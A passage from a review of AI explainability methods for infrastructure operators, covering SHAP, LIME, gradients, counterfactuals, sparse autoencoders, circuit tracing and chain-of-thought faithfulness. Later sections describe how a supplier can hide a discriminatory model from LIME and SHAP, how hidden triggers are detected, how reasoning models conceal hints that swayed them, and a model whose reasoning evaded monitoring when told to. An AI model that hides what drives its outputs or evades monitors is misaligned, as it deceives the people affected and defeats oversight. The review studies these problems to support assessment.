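LIME works with any model the user can run, including a closed vendor model, but it needs many runs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation. This took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling. The plant could repeat the procedure a few times and check whether the inputs keep the same ranking.

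More runs won't help if no straight line fits the model's behaviour near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues say there may then be no faithful explanation of this form, and suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. The list of parts can also be unsuitable. If a network labels photographs as old-fashioned because of their sepia tint, no selection of image patches can explain the label.

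LIME can still help developers find faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

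### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly. Neural networks are trained with gradients, so the software to calculate them already exists, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input. This makes gradients the easiest and fastest of these methods to calculate. For an image, the gradients of all the pixels form a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most. If a network was trained to detect cracked insulators in photographs of power lines, an engineer would hope the bright pixels were on the insulator and not on the sky.

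The pump needs a formula for what happens between the readings in the table. A simple one that fits all four is

$$f(t,v) = 0.10 + 0.20t + 0.10v + 0.40tv$$

where $t$ and $v$ go from 0 (the usual reading) to 1 (tonight's). At tonight's readings the gradient is 0.60 for temperature and 0.50 for vibration, as with LIME's steepest weights.

Gradients can miss an important input when a model's output levels off, which researchers call saturation. If a network's predicted risk reached 0.99 at 100°C and stayed there at higher temperatures, the gradient for temperature at 110°C would be zero, even though the heat had caused the high predicted risk.

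Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplying by the change in the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the pump's temperature this is $\int_0^1 (0.20 + 0.40\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.40$, and for vibration it is 0.30. These results match the Shapley values because the formula is simple. A real network can respond less smoothly between the usual readings and tonight's, and then the two methods may disagree. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, but, like Shapley values, they depend on the baseline. In practice, the software evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

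Several other methods build on the same idea. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input to get a cleaner map. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, then traces the differences back to the inputs in a single pass. Grad-CAM is for image networks and works from one of the last layers, where each value covers a whole region of the picture, so its maps show coarse patches instead of single pixels. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, so a plant with a closed vendor model can use them only if the vendor builds them in.

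### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it mainly for people affected by automated decisions, such as an applicant who would have got a loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. For the pump, a counterfactual could be that the alarm would have stayed silent if the bearing had been just below 80°C and everything else had been the same.

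To find one, a program searches for altered inputs $x'$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output the user wants to reach and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the real inputs. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in the inputs after dividing each one by how much that input typically varies. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two inputs, which makes them easy to read.

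With the simple formula for the pump, the predicted risk falls to 0.50 if the temperature drops from 90°C to 80°C, or if the vibration drops from 7 to 4 mm per second. Suppose that temperature typically varies by 5°C and vibration by 1 mm per second. Dividing each change by its typical variation gives a distance of 2 for temperature and 3 for vibration, so the program reports the temperature change. If vibration typically varied by 2 mm per second, its distance would be 1.5 and the program would report the vibration change instead.

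Wachter and colleagues found similar effects with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for one student to get an average prediction. Under a plain measure of distance, the student's grade average had to fall from 3.1 to 1.5. Under their preferred measure, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactual also changed race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on it.

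Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and this often helps. The two counterfactuals for the pump show that lowering either reading alone would have silenced the alarm, so both had to be high for the network to raise it. The Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.30 don't show this.

Wachter and colleagues assume that each input can change while the others stay the same, and they don't model causes. They argue that an accurate causal model is very difficult to build, and that people don't need one to check their data for mistakes or challenge a decision. Maintenance crews do need one, because a counterfactual describes what would change the network's output, not what would fix the bearing. If the crew cooled the bearing with a fan, the alarm might stop while the damage got worse.

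| Method | What it needs | Result for the pump alarm | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The ability to run the model; reference records | Temperature 0.40, vibration 0.30 | Up to $2^d$ groups of inputs, fewer with sampling | The baseline is suitable, and one number per input is enough |
| LIME | The ability to run the model | Temperature 0.40 to 0.60, vibration 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the weights | Thousands of runs | A simple model fits well near this input |
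| Plain gradient | Access to the network | Temperature 0.60, vibration 0.50 | One backward pass | The effect of a tiny change is informative |
| Integrated gradients | Access to the network; a baseline | Temperature 0.40, vibration 0.30 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | The baseline and the path from it are suitable |
| Counterfactual | A way to search the model's inputs; a measure of distance | Just below 80°C, or just below 4 mm per second | A search, usually from several starting points | Each input can change on its own |

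### Features inside a language model

These methods are less helpful for large language models. A prompt can contain thousands of words, and a score for each one would reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look inside the model for the concepts it uses.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many of them.

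A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate these patterns:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ at one layer.
2. They train an encoder to turn $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, called features, and a decoder to turn $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activations.
3. The training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active for any piece of text.
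4. For each feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and gives it a label. A feature that responds to passages about worn seals and dripping pipes might get the label "leak".
5. To test the label, the researchers turn the feature up or down inside the language model and see whether its answers change as expected.

The method produces a dictionary of labelled features and a list of those active on a given prompt. It requires access to the model's internal activations and a lot of computing power. It assumes that the model's concepts correspond to such features, and that the reconstruction of the activations keeps what matters. The labels are a matter of judgement and can be too narrow. For example, a feature labelled "leak" might respond to any description of damaged equipment.

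### Tracing the connections between features

A dictionary of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. The connections are hard to follow because much of the calculation happens in parts of the model called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained that a typical feature from a sparse autoencoder combines a very large number of MLP units, each with its own non-linear response. Tracing a connection through all of them produces a diagram too large to use.

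Transcoders are an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder instead imitates a step of the model's computation. It takes the same input as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and learns to produce the same output, but uses a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. Researchers can then trace connections from feature to feature without going through the MLP's original neurons.

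Circuit tracing applies this idea to a whole model. Its main description is *Circuit Tracing*, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for all the MLPs. The ones Ameisen and colleagues used are "cross-layer", meaning that a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. The result is called a replacement model.
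2. Choose a prompt and run the replacement model on it. Wherever its calculation differs from the original model's, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each word, active feature and error term on later features and on the model's next word.
4. Remove the weak connections and label what is left. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model may have got from the prompt to its answer.
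5. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a plant's AI maintenance assistant reads that pump A has a seized bearing and tells operators to start pump B. In an attribution graph, features for "seized bearing" and "pump A" might feed into one for "standby equipment", which makes "B" more likely as the next word. An engineer would find that reassuring, but less so if most of the influence came from a feature for "second item in a list".

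A graph covers only one prompt, and someone has to interpret it. It also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. The error terms show where the two differ, but they don't explain what the original model does there.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. They took attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as given when building their graphs, so an engineer could see that information had passed from one word to another but not why the model had connected them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain these connections through the features at both ends. An open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, lets other researchers build and test such graphs for models that already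 have transcoders.

Mechanistic interpretability tools have developed largely separately from the methods that score inputs. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey discusses mechanistic interpretability only where it helps to mark the boundary of the survey's scope.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The maintenance assistant might write that the bearing temperature is rising, that pump B passed its last test, and that the operators should therefore start pump B. Reading this text requires no special tools or access to the model's internals, and generating it takes only extra time and computing.

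A language model generates text one piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input for the next piece. Steps it writes before the answer can therefore influence that answer, but a justification that a user requests afterwards comes too late to do so. Even the earlier steps don't fully explain the answer, because the model does a great deal of calculation to produce each piece, and none of it appears in the text.

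With sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, researchers measure the model's activations and then interpret them, whereas a chain of thought is an account written by the model being explained. The model's training may have favoured reasoning that reads well. Some providers show their customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the plant may be reading a second model's description of what the first one wrote.

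### Which methods infrastructure operators can use

It is hard to establish how many infrastructure operators routinely use these methods. The best-documented example here comes from health care. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient in intensive care would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT showed that the slightly more accurate one gave noticeable weight to the patient's age and gender, while the other gave them almost none. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the second network was less biased, but a regulator would want to ask about the difference.

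The explainability methods an operator can use depend largely on the model. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) lists LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactuals as methods that work with any model, while TreeSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients work only with particular types. Much of the AI in infrastructure predicts faults or demand from tables of readings, which suits SHAP and LIME well. A small utility that buys a closed model may be limited to methods that work with any model, unless the supplier provides its own explanations.

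Explanations also need to arrive in time to be useful. The DeepLIFT results took one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is fast enough when a bearing is expected to fail tomorrow but too slow when an operator has one minute to understand an alert. Circuit tracing is much less practical in a control room, since it needs access to the model's internals and a specialist to read each graph. A chain of thought is available immediately to anyone whose language model displays one, so it may well become the explanation operators see most often.

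## Do explanations show what the model actually computed?

Researchers test an explanation's consequences because nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's output to compare it with. If high temperature contributed to the pump alarm, setting the temperature back to normal should lower the predicted risk. If the explanation describes this network, scrambling the network's weights should change the explanation. Tests like these have exposed serious weaknesses in popular explanation methods, but their results also conflict with one another.

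### Changing the inputs

The most common tests change a model's inputs and check whether the output moves as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. For the test called infidelity, the tester subtracts a change $I$ from the input $x$, multiplies each part of the change by that input's score, and adds up the results. The total is the fall in output that the scores $\phi$ predict. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted fall and the real one:

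$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. For the pump alarm, the Shapley values for temperature and vibration were 0.40 and 0.30, while the gradients were 0.60 and 0.50. The table compares the predictions from each pair of scores with the network's actual behavior.

| Reading set back to its usual level | Real fall in predicted risk | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by gradients |
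|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Vibration | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The design of the test largely determines which method scores better. If the tester resets one reading at a time, the gradients are exactly right and the Shapley values are off by 0.20 each time. Resetting both readings together makes the Shapley values exactly right and leaves the gradients off by 0.40.

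A tester needs only a list of the most important inputs to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness. To measure sufficiency, the tester removes all the other inputs, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the list is good. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the listed inputs instead, which should make the output fall sharply.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict. Suppose the pump network has a third input, motor current, and predicts a risk of 0.80 when all three readings are high. It predicts 0.50 with only temperature high and 0.20 with only vibration high, so temperature ranks higher on sufficiency. With current and temperature high it predicts 0.50, and with current and vibration high it predicts 0.70. Removing vibration therefore lowers the predicted risk by 0.30, while removing temperature lowers it by only 0.10, so vibration ranks higher on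 comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an accurate account of the model still leaves choices to make, and that these must depend on the explanation's purpose. For example, an engineer who suspects that a faulty temperature sensor caused an alarm needs to know what the network would have predicted without that sensor's reading, and comprehensiveness is the closest test for this.

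Deletion tests also require choosing a replacement for each removed input. An engineer can't leave a bearing's temperature reading blank, because the network expects a number, and zero would mean the bearing was at freezing point. In a photograph, the replacement might be random noise or a computer-generated estimate of what was behind the deleted patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in these tests is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

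If a network never saw altered inputs in training, a tester may learn little from its response to them about how it handles real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for calling an explanation faithful. The explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of input changes, and the model's training must have prepared it for those changes. Developers can meet the second condition by hiding random inputs during training, but a plant that has already bought its model can't do this.

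An older solution, ROAR, is to retrain the model without the supposedly important inputs. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it requires the training data, and the tester then studies a different model.

One test that is too easy checks whether an explanation's scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. SHAP is one of these methods, so passing the test is no evidence that it has divided the total correctly among the inputs.

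### Randomising the model

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affected a network's output, are often judged by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. The researchers took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working back until no learned weights remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced.

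Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. So did maps that combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

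After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the integrated gradients map. But when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the map's correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. A person looking at the map could easily have missed how much it had changed.

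Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, getting more than 95% right, but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the networks had learned what digits look like.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) re-examined the original test and found that the result depends on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network. The original test may have been unfair to some methods because a photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight.

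The test can rule out a method for a particular task, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's explanations are correct. A method that multiplied the network's weights by arbitrary numbers would also pass, because it would give a different answer for a random network.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can check explanations against a known answer by building a rule into the model themselves. For example, they might train a network on photographs in which a small pattern in the corner always changes the label, then see whether an explanation points to the corner. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods the way programmers test small pieces of software.

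Explanations can help find planted rules. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting hidden triggers in AI models, describes work at Boston University that used gradients and integrated gradients to look for these triggers. The method relies on a sabotaged network giving unusually high importance to the trigger. The report warns that such methods have limitations.

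A related technique traces an output back to the training examples responsible for it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a small black-and-white grid to 1% of the training images and changed their labels. The best method identified the altered images almost perfectly.

Tests with planted rules favour the explanation method because a planted trigger is usually small, strong and in one place. A real fault, such as a pump-monitoring model's reliance on the brand of data logger, may affect many readings slightly. Success with planted rules therefore shows that a method can find some faults, but gives little idea of how many it would miss.

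Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, planted a rule and then hid it. They built classifiers that used only race or gender to make predictions about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. Many of the altered copies on which LIME and SHAP run a model look unlike any real record, so the researchers trained a second classifier to recognise them. Their combined model $e$ was

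$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ discriminates and $\psi$ uses a harmless input. Real people got the discriminatory decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly saw the harmless one. Slack and colleagues report that this could make a highly discriminatory model's explanations look innocent.

The attack needs a dishonest supplier, and researchers have proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025). An assessor with access to the whole product might also notice the extra classifier. But a plant operator using a closed vendor model lacks that access, and can't assume the supplier is honest when the check is meant to test the supplier's claims. Even an honest supplier's network can behave oddly on unrealistic inputs, and the explanation will then partly describe behaviour that never occurs in service.

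### When methods disagree

An engineer who doesn't know the correct explanation might run several explanation methods and rely on whatever they agree about. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this often fails. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output.

The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Another network predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

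Agreement between explanation methods was both highest and lowest on images. The rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Defenders can reply that the methods measure different things, and the results on tabular data support this. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients agreed well with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. The two groups disagreed with each other, which is expected if the first measures how sensitive the output is to an input and the second measures how much the input contributed. An engineer who knew which measure mattered could choose between them.

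In practice, people often don't choose this way. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This reduces confusion but doesn't make the explanations correct. In the pump example, Shapley values and gradients already agree on which reading matters more, but neither shows how the two readings interact.

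### What feature scores cannot tell anyone

Better software can't remove every failure of explanation methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some popular scores for input features can be no better than guessing at showing how a model behaves near a given input.

Their main theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. With a linear method, if the model just adds together a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

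Suppose the pump's bearing is at 90°C and an engineer wants to know whether the predicted risk would rise or fall as the temperature moved between 85°C and 95°C. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values outside this range. The usual temperature of 70°C is one.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a few straight-line sections outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

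Suppose two networks use only temperature, and both predict a risk of 0.10 at 70°C and 0.80 at 90°C. In the first, the risk is still rising at 90°C, while in the second it reached 0.90 at 85°C and is falling by 90°C. Completeness requires temperature's score to equal the change in predicted risk, $0.80-0.10=0.70$, in both networks, so an engineer can't use that score to tell them apart.

The general proof extends this trick. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both. They keep the model's behaviour inside the range and change it outside until the average on the baseline gives the score they want. Linearity means the same construction works when the model has other inputs that it ignores.

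Anyone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours will decide poorly for some models. The decision's worst-case sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present) and worst-case specificity (the chance of not reporting one that is absent) add up to no more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether the worst cases are rare. In a simple family of curves, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each explanation method to predict whether raising an individual input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular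 data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't rule out other uses of the scores. A score of 0.70 correctly measures how much the pump's predicted risk differs from its usual level, but it is a misuse to read it as a prediction of what would happen if the bearing got hotter. For a small enough change in temperature, the plain gradient can be used to predict that reliably.

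For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to ten particular inputs more than 90% of the time and never report it falsely, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this won't work for every pixel of a photograph. But a plant that wants to know how its network responds between 85°C and 95°C, with vibration fixed, can try a few hundred temperatures.

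*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of inputs that rise and fall together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two such inputs have equal effects, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, and in the paper's simulations the order flipped close to 50% of the time. Temperature and vibration rise together in a failing bearing, so retraining the pump network could reverse their ranking even if the pump and the network's accuracy stayed the same. The new ranking might still be faithful to the new network, but treating it as a fact about bearings would be a mistake. If one input has a clearly larger effect, the conditional version of SHAP can recover the right order.

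### Intervening inside the model

A model can reach the same output in different ways, and tests that check only the output can't distinguish them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines image explanations that preserve a network's output while its internal activity changes. For example, a network might recognise a bird from its beak in the full photograph, but from the background after someone covers part of the image. An explanation could score well on the covered photograph without identifying what the network used in the full one.

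Researchers therefore also test explanations by changing something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into labelled features. The researchers scored the features with SHAP, then turned them up or down in the language model and measured the effects. With a linear model of the features, SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered (its importance scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the real effects), but not of whether they pushed the output up or down (the correlation for direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero). The linear model's own weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

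Researchers run similar tests on circuits, the small parts of a network that they believe carry out particular tasks. In a typical test, described in *MechRL* (2026), they run the model on a normal input but overwrite everything outside the circuit with activity from an altered input. If the model's prediction barely changes, the circuit counts as faithful. Methods for finding circuits are improving. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found more faithful circuits than earlier methods had on several tasks in a shared benchmark.

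However, a circuit with a higher faithfulness score can do worse on new examples. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found this in some pairs of circuits that were the same size and came from the same method. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit from these misranked pairs lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The size of the problem depended on what the researchers put in place of the rest of the network. Deletion tests on inputs have the same difficulty.

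Circuit tracing produces graphs of a replacement model, so they must also be tested on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, reports switching off features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicted. The test covered 86 graphs from the paper's own case studies, and the paper acknowledges that these are not an independent sample.

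This makes it difficult to give a meaningful figure for the share of cases that circuit tracing explains. The figure would depend on which prompts the researchers tried, how much of the answer a graph had to account for, and who judged the result. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing takes a lot of computation for long written reasoning, so the method is hardest to use on the complicated cases where an assessor would most want it.

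Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results, sometimes in the same study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the true features. An autoencoder can evidently copy a model's activity well without separating it into the right parts.

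Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on real models with versions in which some of the important components stayed random. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for how interpretable their features were and 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour, and the partly random versions scored nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.73.

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
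| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly say that a feature is useful if it lets a developer edit a model, whatever the feature's origin, and that artificial data may not resemble a language model's activity. The experiment shows that the usual measures can't establish whether autoencoders have found real features, but it doesn't prove that autoencoders fail to find them. An engineer who sees a feature labelled "leak" should therefore ask for evidence that it performs better than a random one.

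*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes broader requirements. Researchers should check how much of a behaviour their explanation covers, whether it still holds when the random seed or wording changes, and whether the components they identified are necessary, sufficient and specific to that behaviour. An explanation that passed all these checks would be much stronger than most available today.

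### Does written reasoning report what influenced the answer?

Researchers have a simple way to test whether a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, shows what influenced that answer. They ask a multiple-choice question and include a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

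Models' explanations often leave out information that influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time. It then examines 10,506 cases in which 12 models with publicly available weights followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of these cases, the hint appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

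Which text the user can see matters a great deal. In an earlier analysis of the same 12 models, words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A plant whose supplier shows only the answer would miss most of these warnings. The figures come from keyword matching and may overstate disclosure, because a text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model relied on it.

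Another approach is to edit the model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a crucial step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The results varied with the model and the task, so a good result on arithmetic problems is weak evidence of how faithful the reasoning will be in advice on pumps. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

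Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that took illogical shortcuts and presented them as sound reasoning. To test whether the models could detect these errors, the researchers asked them to review their own answers in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its answers that human reviewers had confirmed contained a shortcut. But it also flagged 40 others, so this is weak evidence that it had detected the shortcuts while answering.

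Defenders of written reasoning often make a more modest claim, that people can use it to monitor a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. Such reasoning is useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way. For example, if a maintenance assistant writes that it recommends pump B because the pump passed its last test, staff can look up the result.

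Emmons and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitors. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become substantially harder to monitor. However, the finding came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring.

### Which demands the evidence can support

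Imperfect explanations are useful to developers looking for faults because they can check each lead. If SHAP suggests that the pump network relies on the brand of data logger, they can swap the brand in the records and see whether the predictions change. A false lead takes an afternoon to rule out. But they can't conclude anything from an explanation that shows no fault, because the method may have missed a fault or the supplier may have hidden one.

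To certify the most critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. A correlation of 0.26 with a model's real behaviour, or a circuit that works on selected prompts, falls far short of that standard. An assessor could still accept narrow claims, such as that the network's output doesn't change with the pump's serial number anywhere in a stated range of readings. An explanation would at most suggest which claim to test, and the evidence would come from running the network thousands of times.

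An operator responding to a bearing alarm needs to know whether the explanation for that alarm is right, but most of the tests measure how a method performs on average. The operator can't use a correlation across many outputs to tell whether this alarm is one of the cases where the method fails. It would be safer to show the operator a direct calculation, such as the risk the network would predict if the temperature sensor had given its usual reading. The software can calculate this exactly and almost instantly, but the result describes the network and doesn't show whether the bearing is failing. The operator can also check facts mentioned in the model's written reasoning, but the evidence doesn't justify treating that reasoning as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

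## Do explanations help operators catch errors?

People who want operators to see explanations usually assume that an operator who knows a model's reasons will accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Even a faithful explanation could fail to achieve this, because to reject a wrong answer the operator has to notice that the reasons are bad and be willing to overrule the model.

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, makes operators less likely to catch a model's false alarms and missed faults. An operator with this bias might shut down a healthy pump because the model raised an alarm, or ignore a grinding noise because it raised no alarm. Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss good advice. Bloomfield and Rushby say that human supervisors typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely.

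Overall accuracy can hide automation bias. Suppose the pump model gives 100 warnings, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, staff act on 72 of the right warnings and reject 6 of the wrong ones, for 78 good decisions. The supplier then adds a fluent explanation to every warning, and staff act on 86 of the right ones and reject 2 of the wrong ones. They now make 88 good decisions and probably say they trust the model more, but they catch only a third as many of its errors. To learn whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers therefore have to look at the cases the model gets wrong.

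Many studies don't test whether explanations help operators catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people agree with any advice would have appeared to improve accuracy. Other studies measure only attitudes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one type of heat map as easy to understand and trustworthy, but the survey couldn't show whether the maps improved diagnoses.

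### Experiments with clinicians

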